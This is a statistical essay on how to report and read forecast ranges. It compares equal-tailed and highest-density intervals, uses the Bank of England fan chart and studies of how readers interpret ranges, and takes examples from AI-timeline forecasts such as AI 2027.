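Tests by Liu and colleagues showed that highest-density intervals computed from simulated outcomes are noisy. But in their right-skewed test case, the upper ends of the equal-tailed intervals also varied a lot, because few draws land in the thin tail.

A standard approximation for the standard error of a percentile from $N$ independent draws is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ divided by the density at that percentile, where $p$ is the probability below it. With 500 draws from the running example, the 90th percentile at 18.0 years has a standard error of about 1.4 years. The upper end of the highest-density interval, at 11.7 years, is close to the 80th percentile. Its standard error would be about 0.75 years if we knew in advance which percentile it was, but the search for the narrowest window adds to that. As a percentage of each endpoint, the two errors are 8 and 6 percent,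 not counting the error from the search.

No draw of an arrival time is exactly zero, so an interval that runs from one draw to another can never start at zero, even when the true highest-density interval does. Liu and colleagues add an artificial draw at zero before they compute the interval, and their weighted averages then move the lower end towards zero.

Sampling noise is a good reason to prefer the equal-tailed interval when each draw takes hours to compute. It is a weak reason for most forecasting models, which can produce a million draws in a few extra seconds, and it does not arise when the forecaster has a formula for the distribution.

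### What the reader will use the range for

Andrew Gelman, a co-author of the work on shortest intervals, does not think the choice has a general answer. He wrote on the forum for the statistical software Stan that "there is no right or wrong way to define a posterior interval" and that the choice depends on the goals of communication. He compares intervals to graphs, which help people understand a distribution and can be better or worse depending on the context. He adds that a 90 percent interval of any sort is never the answer to a decision question.

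The last claim is a little too strong, because certain costs do lead to each interval. Suppose an organisation must choose in advance a window of years in which to keep a response team on standby, at a cost of 1 unit per year. If an arrival outside the window costs 10 units for each year it misses by, the total cost equals the interval score at 80 percent. In the running example, the window with the lowest expected cost is then the equal-tailed interval, 1.4 to 18.0 years.

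If every miss costs 42 units regardless of its size, the organisation should be on standby whenever the saving exceeds the cost of standby, which happens when the density is above 1/42, or 2.4 percent per year. The best window is then the highest-density interval, 0.3 to 11.7 years. The costs determine the density cut-off, which determines the coverage level. With the same costs and a median of 10 years, the best window would have only 66 percent coverage.

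These cases suggest that the highest-density interval in calendar time better serves a reader who mainly wants the likely years and for whom a surprise thirty years late is about as harmful as one three years late. A reader for whom every further year of delay matters needs the upper percentile, which the equal-tailed interval gives directly.

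## How the kind of range shifts the apparent centre

Readers of a forecast often want a single date as well as a range. When the forecaster prints only the range, readers have to infer the date from its two ends. The date they infer depends on the kind of range, because equal-tailed and highest-density intervals shrink towards different points as their coverage falls.

An equal-tailed interval with 20 percent coverage runs from the 40th to the 60th percentile, and one with 2 percent coverage runs from the 49th to the 51st. As coverage falls towards zero, the two ends converge on the median, whatever the shape of the distribution. A highest-density interval gets shorter as the horizontal line across the density curve rises towards the peak, so its ends converge on the mode. In the running example, the median is 5 years and the mode is 1.84 years.

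| Coverage level | Equal-tailed interval (years) | Its midpoint | Highest-density interval (years) | Its midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 to 25.9 | 13.4 | 0.2 to 18.1 | 9.1 |
| 80% | 1.4 to 18.0 | 9.7 | 0.3 to 11.7 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 2.5 to 9.8 | 6.2 | 0.6 to 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 3.9 to 6.4 | 5.2 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 4.4 to 5.7 | 5.0 | 1.5 to 2.3 | 1.9 |

### Finding a centre from two ends

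The easiest way to get a centre from a range is to take its midpoint. For the 80 percent equal-tailed interval this is 9.7 years, almost double the median, and the forecast probability of a later arrival is only 25 percent. The midpoint of the highest-density interval, 6.0 years, is much closer to the median, but only by coincidence. It is below the median at coverage levels under about 74 percent and above it at higher levels. Two forecasters with identical beliefs can therefore seem to disagree by several years if one publishes an 80 percent range and the other a 90 percent range.

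On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint does not depend on the coverage level. It is the square root of the product of the two ends. The equal-tailed ends are the median divided and multiplied by the same factor, so the factor cancels:

$$\sqrt{1.39 \times 18.01} = 5.00.$$

The highest-density ends lie equally far from the mode on the logarithmic scale, at $z = -1-d$ and $z = -1+d$, so

$$\sqrt{5e^{-1-d} \times 5e^{-1+d}} = 5e^{-1} = 1.84.$$

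On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of a lognormal forecast's equal-tailed range is exactly the median and the midpoint of its highest-density range is the mode, at any coverage level. This is only approximately true for other right-skewed shapes, and it can fail badly for some of them.

A reader who knows that the forecast is lognormal can recover the whole distribution from a range's two ends and its coverage level, but only if the reader also knows which kind of range it is. A reader who mistakes the highest-density interval, 0.3 to 11.7 years, for an equal-tailed one will infer a median of 1.84 years instead of 5. The inferred median is 9.2 years if the equal-tailed interval, 1.4 to 18.0 years, is taken for a highest-density one.

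### Ranges that leave out the median

Any interval with more than 50 percent coverage must contain the median, because at most half of the probability lies on either side of it. Below that level, a highest-density interval can miss the median completely. In the running example, its upper end reaches 5 years when $d = 1$, and the coverage is then

$$\Phi(0) - \Phi(-2) = 0.500 - 0.023 = 0.477.$$

For a lognormal forecast whose logarithm has standard deviation $\sigma$, every highest-density interval with coverage below $0.5 - \Phi(-2\sigma)$ lies entirely below the median. This threshold is 19 percent for a narrow forecast with $\sigma = 0.25$, about 47.7 percent for $\sigma = 1$, and close to 50 percent for a very wide forecast.

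Equal-tailed intervals can miss the mode in the same way. In the running example, this happens at any coverage below 68 percent. The 50 percent interval, for instance, runs from 2.5 to 9.8 years and leaves out the most likely arrival time.

Neither omission affects a single range with 80 or 90 percent coverage. Both matter when a forecaster draws several ranges on one chart and shades the innermost one darkest, because the dark band then looks like the centre of the forecast.

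### The Bank of England's fan chart

The Bank of England has published its inflation forecast as a well-known chart of this kind since February 1996. Before that, it drew a central line in a shaded area that extended above and below the line by the average absolute error of the past ten years. Inflation would normally have landed in this area just over half of the time. But Britton, Fisher and Whitley wrote in *The Inflation Report projections*, the Bank's 1998 account of the chart, that readers often mistook the area's edges for upper and lower limits and paid too much attention to small changes in the line.

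The Bank replaced this chart with the *fan chart*, a set of red bands that widen and fade further into the future. The forecast for each quarter is a *two-piece normal* distribution, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another, scaled to the same height at the mode. If the right half has the larger standard deviation, the forecast is skewed towards high inflation.

As Britton and colleagues describe it, the Bank's rule for the bands amounts to lowering a horizontal line from the peak of the density curve and stopping each time the two crossing points enclose another 10 percent of the probability. The first stop gives the central band, in the deepest red. Each later stop adds a lighter band on each side until the bands cover 90 percent, and the rest of the chart stays white.

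The result is a stack of highest-density intervals with coverage levels from 10 to 90 percent. The Bank began each forecast with the assumptions it considered most likely and treated the resulting projection as the mode, so the projection always fell in the deepest band. Britton and colleagues acknowledged that the mean and median could fall outside that band if the risks were heavily unbalanced.

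The chart did not show how the probability split between the two sides. For a two-piece normal, this is easy to work out. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the standard deviations of the left and right halves. The probability below the mode is

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}.$$

Two points on opposite sides of the mode have equal density when they are the same number of standard deviations from it, each measured with the standard deviation for its own side. Each pair of bands therefore divides its 10 percent between the two sides in the same proportion as the whole distribution, and so is the probability in the white space beyond the last band.

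Wallis (2004), in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*, lists the mode, mean and standard deviation of 22 of the Bank's one-year-ahead forecasts. The November 1997 forecast is the most skewed, with a mode of 2.19 percent, a mean of 2.72 percent and a standard deviation of 0.75 points. These figures imply that $\sigma_1$ is about 0.38 and $\sigma_2$ about 1.05, so 27 percent of the probability lies below the mode and 73 percent above it. The median is 2.62 percent. The next table compares the bands under the Bank's rule with equal-tailed bands from the same distribution.

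| Part of the forecast | Bank's rule (highest-density) | Equal-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest band, 10% | 2.14 to 2.32 | 2.52 to 2.72 |
| Inner 50% | 1.93 to 2.90 | 2.16 to 3.19 |
| Whole fan, 90% | 1.56 to 3.91 | 1.68 to 4.10 |
| Probability below and above the fan | 2.7% and 7.3% | 5% and 5% |

The inflation target was 2.5 percent at the time. Under the Bank's rule, the deepest band lies entirely below the target, although the forecast gives a 56 percent chance of inflation above it. With equal-tailed bands, the deepest band lies just above the target. The calculation uses the Bank's later, revised parameters for this forecast, so the printed chart may have differed slightly.

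Kenneth Wallis, an econometrician at the University of Warwick, had proposed equal-tailed bands a few years earlier. In *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, Wallis (1999) redrew the chart with these bands and argued that the new version better reflected how far the balance of risks lay above the inflation target. He also objected that the Bank's choices implied an "all-or-nothing" loss function, which treats all misses as equally bad. The same loss function made the highest-density interval the best standby window in the previous section. Wallis considered it unrealistic for inflation, and a 3-point miss does seem worse than a half-point miss.

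The Bank kept its bands despite Wallis's advice to use percentiles. In *Contribution to Panel Discussion*, from a Bank of Canada workshop in October 2007, Wallis (2007) said, "I have not changed my view, nor has the Bank!" He pointed out that bands of the same colour held unequal probabilities above and below the centre, that the tails were also unequal, and that the Bank reported none of these values.

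The Bank disclosed the skew in the chart's caption, which explained that the bands would be wider on the side with more risk. But readers cannot tell from a wider band whether the chance of inflation beyond the upper edge is 5 percent or 7.3 percent, and the deepest colour still marks the mode.

For most of the forecasts, the difference was small. Of the 22 forecasts, 13 were skewed upwards, 5 were symmetric and 4 were skewed downwards. The mean exceeded the mode by only 0.075 points on average. With that skew and a typical standard deviation, the probabilities beyond the 90 percent fan are 4.6 and 5.4 percent. The width of the fans was a larger problem, and redrawing the bands would not have fixed it. Wallis found that 15 of the 22 outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about 11 should have been.

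### Flat, bell-shaped or peaked

The fan chart showed several bands, but most forecasts of dates give only one range, and readers must imagine how the probability is spread within it. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of what people imagine. Answers varied substantially between people, and the pattern was similar whether the range described an outcome or a probability. More numerate participants were more likely to picture something like a bell curve. Simple graphics made the answers more alike.

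In an earlier experiment, reported in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) gave 194 psychology students the average annual rainfall of four fictitious towns, each with a range around the average. One town had an average of 30 inches and a 95 percent chance of a total between 18 and 42. The four ranges had different coverage levels but all fitted the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 6 inches. The students then estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average, and the researchers checked which of three distribution shapes best matched each set of answers.

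| Coverage of the range | Range around the average | Bell curve | More peaked than a bell curve | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ±5 inches | 79 | 83 | 32 |
| 75% | ±7 inches | 78 | 68 | 48 |
| 90% | ±10 inches | 54 | 55 | 85 |
| 95% | ±12 inches | 38 | 62 | 94 |

At 95 percent coverage, almost half of the students gave answers that best fitted a flat shape. On average, these students put the chance of rainfall within 6 inches of the average at roughly 48 percent instead of the correct 68. The classification is rough because it rests on three answers per range and all three shapes often fitted well, but the trend across coverage levels is strong.

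Rinne and Mazzocco partly disagree with Dieckmann and colleagues about numeracy. In the rainfall experiment, students with higher mathematics scores were less likely to imagine a sharp peak, which agrees with Dieckmann and colleagues, but they were no less likely to imagine a flat shape. At 95 percent coverage, 52 percent of the top scorers gave flat answers, compared with 35 percent of the lowest scorers. Rinne and Mazzocco tested students at a selective university under time pressure, so their results may not apply to the general public.

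A flat shape is also common when people interpret confidence intervals, which concern measured quantities rather than future outcomes. Kalinowski, Lai and Cumming (2018), in *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*, surveyed 101 honours and graduate students, two thirds of them in psychology. From six drawings, 31 percent picked one that was flat between the limits. Many students also thought the likelihood dropped suddenly at the limits. When the researchers asked for a 50 percent interval based on a 95 percent one, 30 percent of responses made it exactly half as long. Half is nearly right for a flat shape, but the correct length for a bell curve is about a third.

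If a reader sees the 80 percent range of 1.4 to 18.0 years and assumes that the remaining 20 percent is split evenly outside it, they will put the median at 9.7 years whether they imagine a flat shape or a bell curve, because both are symmetric. Both shapes also make an early arrival seem less likely than it is. The running example gives a 24 percent chance of arrival within 2.5 years, but a flat shape implies 15 percent and a bell curve 13 percent.

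Readers may also assume whichever distribution suits them. In two studies, *Seeing what you want to see* (2017) found that people's motives and worldviews affected the distribution they perceived behind an ambiguous range. Differences in numeracy and reasoning ability did not explain the effect, but it was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

### The middle of a range and its edges

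In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) tested whether readers take the middle of a range as the most likely value. They told 195 psychology students in Norway that experts expected the water level of a lake to rise by 20 to 60 cm over a weekend, then asked them to fill in the number that one of the experts would call "most likely". About half (50.3 percent) wrote 40 cm, the exact midpoint. The average answer was lower, at 34.5 cm, because the other students chose values such as 20 or 30 cm more often than values in the upper half.

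The midpoint was the most common answer, but far from universal. A tendency to choose lower values would bring readers closer to the median of a right-skewed forecast. This was a single question about a lake, though, and it is unclear whether people would do the same with dates.

Once the outcome is known, the middle of the range seems to matter much less than its edges. In another experiment, Teigen and colleagues told 180 students that one hydrologist had predicted a rise of 40 cm and another a rise of 20 to 60 cm. Different groups then learned that the actual rise was 40, 50, 60 or 70 cm. Ratings of the 40 cm forecast fell as the actual rise moved further from 40 cm. Ratings of the range were about the same for 40, 50 and 60 cm and fell only at 70 cm, which was outside it.

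People rated a range as less correct when the outcome fell outside it, even when its coverage level was stated. In a third experiment, 248 American participants saw one geologist give a 50 percent range of 4 to 7 km for the reach of a flood, and another give a 90 percent range of 2 to 9 km. Both ranges could come from the same distribution. The flood reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, always outside the first range and within the second. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), the wide range scored 6.06 on average and the narrow one 3.17, even though outcomes should fall outside a 50 percent range half of the time.

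If readers judge date forecasts in this way, the kind of range will affect a forecaster's reputation. In the running example, an arrival between 11.7 and 18.0 years is inside the 80 percent equal-tailed interval but outside the highest-density one, and the reverse is true of an arrival between 0.3 and 1.4 years. Each has a probability of 9.8 percent, so in about one case in five, one range will look right and the other wrong, even though they summarise the same forecast.

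Before the outcome is known, a shorter range may have an advantage. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of research on how people understand uncertainty, describes how people can treat the width of a range as a cue to credibility and expertise. When Teigen and colleagues gave 250 American participants a narrow and a wide range for a lava flow without stating coverage levels, 88 percent thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain, and 87 percent thought that geologist used more advanced models. The highest-density interval is the shorter of the two kinds, so it could make a forecaster seem more certain than another with the same beliefs. This is a guess, because Teigen and colleagues did not compare the two kinds directly.

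### What a printed best estimate changes

Readers have to guess less if the forecaster prints a central value next to the range. Dieckmann and colleagues found that a best estimate made readers more likely to picture a roughly normal distribution. That helps if the forecast is bell-shaped. If it is right-skewed, the best estimate gives readers the right centre but may lead them to imagine the wrong shape around it.

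Readers shown a central value may still think of the range as flat, with every value in it equally likely. Rinne and Mazzocco printed the average with every range, yet 94 of their 194 students gave flat answers at 95 percent coverage.

The central value also had little effect on how people judged forecasts afterwards. In the lava experiment, half of the participants saw only the two ranges, 25 to 35 km and 5 to 55 km, and the other half also read that both geologists considered 30 km most likely. The two groups did not differ significantly in how correct they found the forecasts. In a further experiment with 170 Norwegian students, Teigen and colleagues compared a lava forecast of 20 to 40 km, with 35 km as most likely, with one of 10 to 50 km, with 25 km as most likely. The lava reached 45 km. The first forecast's central value was closer to the outcome, but the students rated the second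 forecast higher because its range included the outcome.

Forecasters who give a central value should say which one it is. In the running example, "most likely 1.8 years" and "median 5 years" are both correct, and either could appear next to the same range. Readers can mix them up, as many did with AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress whose title year was closer to its authors' mode than to their median. The label matters most when the forecast is very skewed, because the choice of summary then has a large effect on the central value.

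## Forecasts with more than one peak

A printed median or mode gives readers a usable centre only if the forecast has one. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 percent to an early scenario, in which a milestone arrives after about 3 years (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1), and 40 percent to a late scenario, in which it arrives after about 20 years (standard deviation 4). The combined forecast distribution is a *mixture*, the weighted average of the two densities:

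$$f(x) = 0.6\,\varphi(x-3) + \frac{0.4}{4}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-20}{4}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve. The density is 24 percent per year at year 3, drops to about 0.03 percent near year 7 and rises to a second peak of 4 percent at year 20.

The mean is 9.8 years, where the density is only 0.15 percent per year. The median is 4.0 years, but it depends heavily on the weights. It would be 5.1 years with 51 percent on the early scenario and 11.8 years with 49 percent. That two-point change moves the median by almost seven years, while the 80 percent equal-tailed interval stays at about 2 to 23 years.

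| Summary | 50% coverage (years) | 80% coverage (years) | Total length at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed interval | 2.8 to 18.7 | 2.0 to 22.7 | 20.7 |
| Shortest single interval | 1.6 to 4.4 | 1.1 to 20.4 | 19.3 |
| Highest-density region | 1.6 to 4.4 | 0.95 to 5.05 and 16.9 to 23.1 | 10.3 |

At 80 percent, the shortest interval differs from the highest-density region because any single interval that contains enough probability has to cross the trough. The shortest interval includes year 10, where the density is 0.2 percent per year, but excludes year 22, where it is 3.5 percent. When the horizontal line drops below 4 percent per year, it cuts the curve at four points instead of two, so the highest-density region leaves out the trough and consists of the two stretches where the curve is above the line.

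### The case for reporting the pieces

The statistician Rob Hyndman made the standard case for highest-density regions in *Computing and graphing highest density regions* (1996), and his software package hdrcde computes them. *Synthesizing Correlations with Computational Likelihood Approach* (2017) recounts his argument that people summarise a distribution by a region because they want a comparatively small set that holds most of the probability. In the example, the region is half as long as either interval. Hyndman had already proposed the same approach for forecasts in *Highest‐density forecast regions for nonlinear and non‐normal time series models* (1995), because many time series models produce skewed or many-peaked densities.

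Unlike either interval, the region also shows the unlikely gap between the peaks. The forecast gives only a 2 percent chance to the whole period from year 8 to year 13, but a planner who sees "2.0 to 22.7 years" might prepare for an arrival around year 12. The region's two pieces suggest making a separate plan for each likely period.

Allowing the region to split has no drawback when there is only one peak, because the region is then a single interval. *Highest Probability Density Conformal Regions* (Sampson and Chan, 2024) introduces a prediction method that approximates the smallest set of several pieces when the outcome has several peaks and the smallest interval when it has one.

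### The case against

Each scenario is symmetric, so half of the excluded 20 percent lies in the gap between the pieces and half lies outside them. A reader who takes the gap to mean "not between 5 and 17 years" would therefore be wrong one time in ten. A journalist who prints only the outermost ends as a single range, 0.95 to 23.1 years, would be publishing a 90 percent interval under an 80 percent label.

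The number of pieces also depends on the coverage level. The late piece first appears at 56.5 percent, when the line reaches the second peak. At 57 percent it is about six weeks long, around year 20. At 50 percent there is no late piece, so the region omits a scenario to which the forecaster gives a 40 percent chance. Even at 80 percent, the region contains 96 percent of the early scenario's probability but only 56 percent of the late one's.

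Part of this imbalance comes from measuring density per year, which lowers the late peak because that scenario is spread over more years. On a logarithmic scale, the late peak is slightly taller than the early one. The 50 percent region then covers 2.7 to 4.0 years and 17.7 to 23.9 years, so it includes parts of both scenarios.

With simulated outcomes, the shortest interval can be computed from the sorted draws alone, but a region requires an estimate of the density curve. Software usually estimates the curve by replacing each draw with a small bump and adding up the bumps. The region depends on the width chosen for the bumps, called the *bandwidth*. A common rule of thumb is 0.9 times the sample's standard deviation, divided by the fifth root of the number of draws. For 10,000 draws from the example, this gives 1.25 years, which is wider than the early scenario's own standard deviation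 because most of the spread in the sample comes from the distance between the scenarios. The 80 percent region then becomes roughly 0.0 to 6.0 and 16.5 to 23.5 years, and it actually contains about 85 percent of the probability.

The same thing happens in an example in the documentation of koma, a statistics package. The sample has 2,000 draws around −2 and 2,000 around 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The left-hand piece of the exact 99 percent region runs from −2.77 to −1.23, but the package prints −3.17 to −0.81. Better bandwidth rules exist, such as the default that Hyndman describes for *hdr.den*, which comes from a 2010 paper specifically on choosing the bandwidth for highest-density regions.

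The last objection is that headlines, most survey forms and most forecast databases have room for only one range. Hyndman's *hdr_table* prints a table with one row per piece, which works in an appendix. The region works better in a chart. In an example on RDocumentation, a site with help pages for statistical software, boxplots built from highest-density regions show the two peaks in how long Old Faithful's eruptions last. Bååth found that a mode with a highest-density interval fails for a two-peaked distribution, and he suggested, among other options, plotting a compact version of the density instead.

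### Where several peaks come from

Forecasts often get several peaks when someone pools the views of experts who disagree. If six of ten experts hold the early view and four the late one, averaging their probabilities gives exactly the mixture above. Averaging their percentiles instead gives a single bell curve centred on 9.8 years with a standard deviation of 2.2. Its 80 percent range is 7.0 to 12.6 years. The mixture gives that range a probability of 1.3 percent, and none of the ten experts gives it more than about 3 percent. Averaging percentiles can be sensible when experts roughly agree, but here it puts most of the probability on outcomes that every expert considers very unlikely.

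A model can also contain a switch between two structures. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the timelines research behind AI 2027, uses one to forecast when AI will outperform the best human programmers while working much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler model extrapolates the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Lifland gave a 45 percent probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, 45 percent to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and 10 percent to growth that slows down.

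The effect of the switch is easy to estimate from Lifland's central values. The time horizon must grow from 15 minutes to 10 working years of 2,000 hours each, an 80,000-fold increase or about 16.3 doublings. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the two main branches need

$$16.3 \times 4.5 \approx 73 \text{ months} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4.5 \times \frac{1-0.9^{16.3}}{0.1} \approx 37 \text{ months}.$$

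These figures leave out the other parts of the model, such as AI speeding up AI research. With those included and all inputs at their medians, the branches give arrival dates of September 2028 and January 2027, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes this model's successor.

A switch of this size need not produce two peaks. Two bell curves with the same standard deviation merge into one peak, whatever their weights, if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. Lifland's 80 percent range for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural logarithmic scale. The branches would therefore have to differ by a factor of more than $e^{2 \times 0.5}$, or about 2.7, to form two peaks, but 73 months is only about twice 37. Uncertainty about the doubling time alone is enough to merge them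 into one lopsided peak.

Lifland's May 2025 update probably blurred the peaks further. The original model fixed at the start of each simulation whether growth was superexponential. In the update, only 25 percent of simulations start with superexponential growth, and others can switch to it as the time horizon grows, so the date of the switch varies between simulations.

The choice of growth assumption can still shift a forecast by several years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, found that switching the successor model from superexponential to purely exponential growth moved his date for the full automation of coding from 2029 to 2034. But when he also assumed the faster doubling time of about 4 months seen in recent data, the exponential version gave 2030. The distance between the branches depends on other uncertain inputs, which is another reason why a forecast that averages over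 all of them may show no second peak.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that disagreement about superexponential growth can lead to "vastly different predictions". They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue, and their forecast is now a weighted mixture of the three. A mixture of methods could easily have several peaks, but these three gave quite similar dates.

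The third cause is too few simulation draws. If a model gives a 2 percent probability to each of several neighbouring years, 500 simulations put about 10 draws in each year, and the count often varies by 3 or so in either direction. A chart with 14 draws in one year, 7 in the next and 13 in the one after seems to have two peaks, but they are only random variation.

### Telling a real second peak from an artefact

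The quickest check is to run more simulations. The difference between two counts has a standard error of about the square root of their sum, so 14 against 7 is a difference of 7 with a standard error of 4.6. If 5,000 simulations gave 140 against 70, the difference would be almost five standard errors, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. For his May 2025 update, Lifland ran 5,000 simulations to measure the effect of each change, and he warned that even the medians were imprecise by a month or two. In one of the updated models, 2027 and 2028 were about tied as the most probable year, which makes a flat top because there is no dip between neighbouring years.

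A forecaster should also redraw the curve with half and with double the bandwidth, and on a logarithmic scale. Small bandwidths create peaks and large ones hide them. *Do probabilistic medium-range temperature forecasts need to allow for non-normality?* shows how a fixed bandwidth can mislead. The fixed-bandwidth method gave a temperature forecast with many peaks for the day when the underlying simulations were most spread out, and a smooth one for the day when they were closest together. The paper warns that the peaks were "simply the output of the model" and not evidence of real ones, because the bandwidth had been tuned to all days at once.

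A peak that survives these checks could still come from a gap in the model, so it helps to label each draw with the branch, expert or input value that produced it. If almost all the draws in the second peak come from one branch, the forecaster can explain the peak and readers can argue about it. The AI 2027 forecast of how quickly AI would progress from a superhuman coder to superintelligence gave more probability to both very fast and very slow progress than its successor does. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes the change to a gap in the old model, which assumed that computing power would stay constant, while the new one lets it grow.

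### Scenario probabilities as the headline

If the forecaster can name the scenarios that produce the peaks, the headline can give a range for each, as in "60 percent early, in 1.7 to 4.3 years; 40 percent late, in 14.9 to 25.1 years". Each range is the 80 percent equal-tailed interval within its scenario, so together they hold 80 percent of the probability, like the highest-density region. The two ranges are 2.5 years longer in total than that region, but they cover both scenarios equally well, and both remain at lower coverage levels.

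This format is also easier to update. If six years pass without an arrival, the probability of the early scenario falls to 0.2 percent. A reader given the scenarios can then discard the early one and keep the late range, while a reader given only "2.0 to 22.7 years" could not tell that the forecast had changed so much.

This works only if the scenarios are distinct. If their ranges overlap heavily, as the two growth branches probably do, an arrival in the overlap is weak evidence about which scenario was right. Direct evidence can be ambiguous too. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, which might be the start of superexponential growth. Kokotajlo leaned instead towards thinking that companies had rapidly scaled up one kind of training and would not be able to keep doing so.

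A forecast can give the probability of arrival by a date in the trough between the peaks. Anyone can check it on that date without deciding which scenario came true. In the example, the probability of arrival within 10 years is 60 percent, and it stays between 59.9 and 60.9 percent for any cut-off from 6 to 12 years.

A range that assumes a single scenario is incomplete without that scenario's probability. Since August 2026, the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. They consider this more informative than estimating how likely various slowdowns are. It also makes their forecasts easier to interpret, because earlier ones mixed the two approaches. But a reader who wants to know when the milestone will arrive has to supply the probability of a slowdown and a range for that case.

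## Choosing between 80 and 90 percent ranges

Raising the coverage level lengthens a skewed forecast's range mostly at the end with the long tail. In the running example, going from 80 to 90 percent moves the top of the equal-tailed interval from 18.0 to 25.9 years and the bottom from 1.4 to 1.0. Each added stretch holds 5 percent of the probability, but the upper one is almost eight years long and the lower one about five months. The interval becomes 50 percent longer, compared with 28 percent for a bell curve.

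A range's percentage level means little unless the reader also knows whether the range is equal-tailed or highest-density. In the running example, the 80 percent equal-tailed interval and the 90 percent highest-density interval both end at about 18 years, and the 90 percent equal-tailed interval and the 95 percent highest-density interval both end at 25.9 years. If one group publishes "90 percent: up to 18 years" and another publishes "80 percent: up to 18 years", the first group seems to expect an earlier arrival, but both may hold the same forecast.

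### The assumed tail

Forecasters usually have more evidence about the middle of a distribution than about its tails. Suppose two forecasters agree that the median is 5 years and that the middle half of the probability lies between 2.5 and 9.8 years. One uses a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. The other uses Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom on that scale, which has a similar shape in the middle but heavier tails.

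| Upper end of the equal-tailed interval | Lognormal (years) | Heavier tails (years) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.8 | 9.8 | none |
| 80% | 18.0 | 21.2 | 18% |
| 90% | 25.9 | 39.8 | 54% |
| 95% | 35.5 | 82.7 | 133% |

The two forecasters differ by about three years at 80 percent, which few readers would notice, but by 14 years at 90 percent. The only cause is their choice of formula, which they may not have thought much about.

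A small chance that the milestone never arrives has a similar effect. If the first forecaster gives that outcome a 3 percent probability and keeps the lognormal for the remaining 97 percent, the top of the 80 percent interval rises from 18.0 to 21.5 years, and the top of the 90 percent interval rises from 25.9 to 38.5 years. At 5 percent, the 80 percent interval ends at 25.3 years, but the 90 percent interval has no finite upper end.

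Economic forecasts provide some evidence that the middle of a distribution is easier to estimate than the tails. In *Censored Density Forecasts*, Mitchell and Weale (2022) studied past errors in the growth forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff and the Bank of England. They fitted a curve using the size of the central errors but only the number of outlying ones. The fitted parameters were much more stable than when the fit used the size of every error, particularly after shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Forecasters of arrival dates have no comparable record of past errors, so the tails of their forecasts depend even more on assumptions.

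### Noise in simulated percentiles

The earlier formula for the standard error of a percentile from $N$ draws divides by the density there. For a lognormal, the density at the percentile $q_p$ is $\varphi(z_p)/(\sigma q_p)$, where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $z_p$ is its $p$ quantile. The error as a share of the percentile is therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(q_p)}{q_p} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\varphi(z_p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

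With $\sigma = 1$ and 1,000 draws, the error is 5.4 percent (about 1.0 years) at the 90th percentile, 6.7 percent (about 1.7 years) at the 95th and 8.4 percent (about 3.0 years) at the 97.5th.

Sampling noise is a weak reason to avoid 90 percent ranges, because the 95th percentile estimated from about 1,500 draws has the same relative precision as the 90th percentile estimated from 1,000. More draws do not help with choosing between the two tails in the table.

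### How many outcomes a check needs

Suppose a checker suspects that ranges labelled 90 percent really cover 80 percent. With $n$ independent outcomes, the share that falls inside has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{n}$ if the true coverage is 90 percent and $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ if it is 80 percent. The checker wants to accuse an honest forecaster at most 5 percent of the time, which takes a margin of 1.645 standard errors, and to catch an overconfident one 80 percent of the time, which takes another 0.84. The gap of 0.10 between the two coverages has to hold both margins:

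$$0.10 = \frac{1.645 \times 0.3 + 0.84 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n = \left(\frac{0.83}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 69.$$

The checker could collect 70 outcomes and object if 12 or more fall outside their 90 percent ranges. A forecaster whose ranges do cover 90 percent of outcomes would have that many misses 4 percent of the time, and one whose ranges cover only 80 percent would have that many 77 percent of the time.

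Bob Carpenter, a developer of the statistical software Stan, ran into this problem with far fewer cases. In *Why I prefer 50% rather than 95% intervals* (2016), Gelman quotes him as saying that he never knew what to do when 4 of 30 cases fell outside their 95 percent intervals. Four or more misses would happen about 6 percent of the time if the intervals had correct coverage and about 35 percent of the time if they really covered 90 percent, so 30 cases are too few to tell which is true.

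Gelman thinks 50 percent intervals are more intuitive to evaluate, because half of them should contain the true value. They are easier to judge by eye, but they need more data. A forecaster whose 90 percent ranges cover 80 percent has made them about 22 percent too short. If the forecast is bell-shaped, perhaps after taking logarithms, and all of this forecaster's ranges are too short by the same proportion, the same test needs these numbers of outcomes:

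| Stated coverage | Actual coverage | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 155 |
| 80% | 68% | 79 |
| 90% | 80% | 69 |
| 95% | 87% | 69 |

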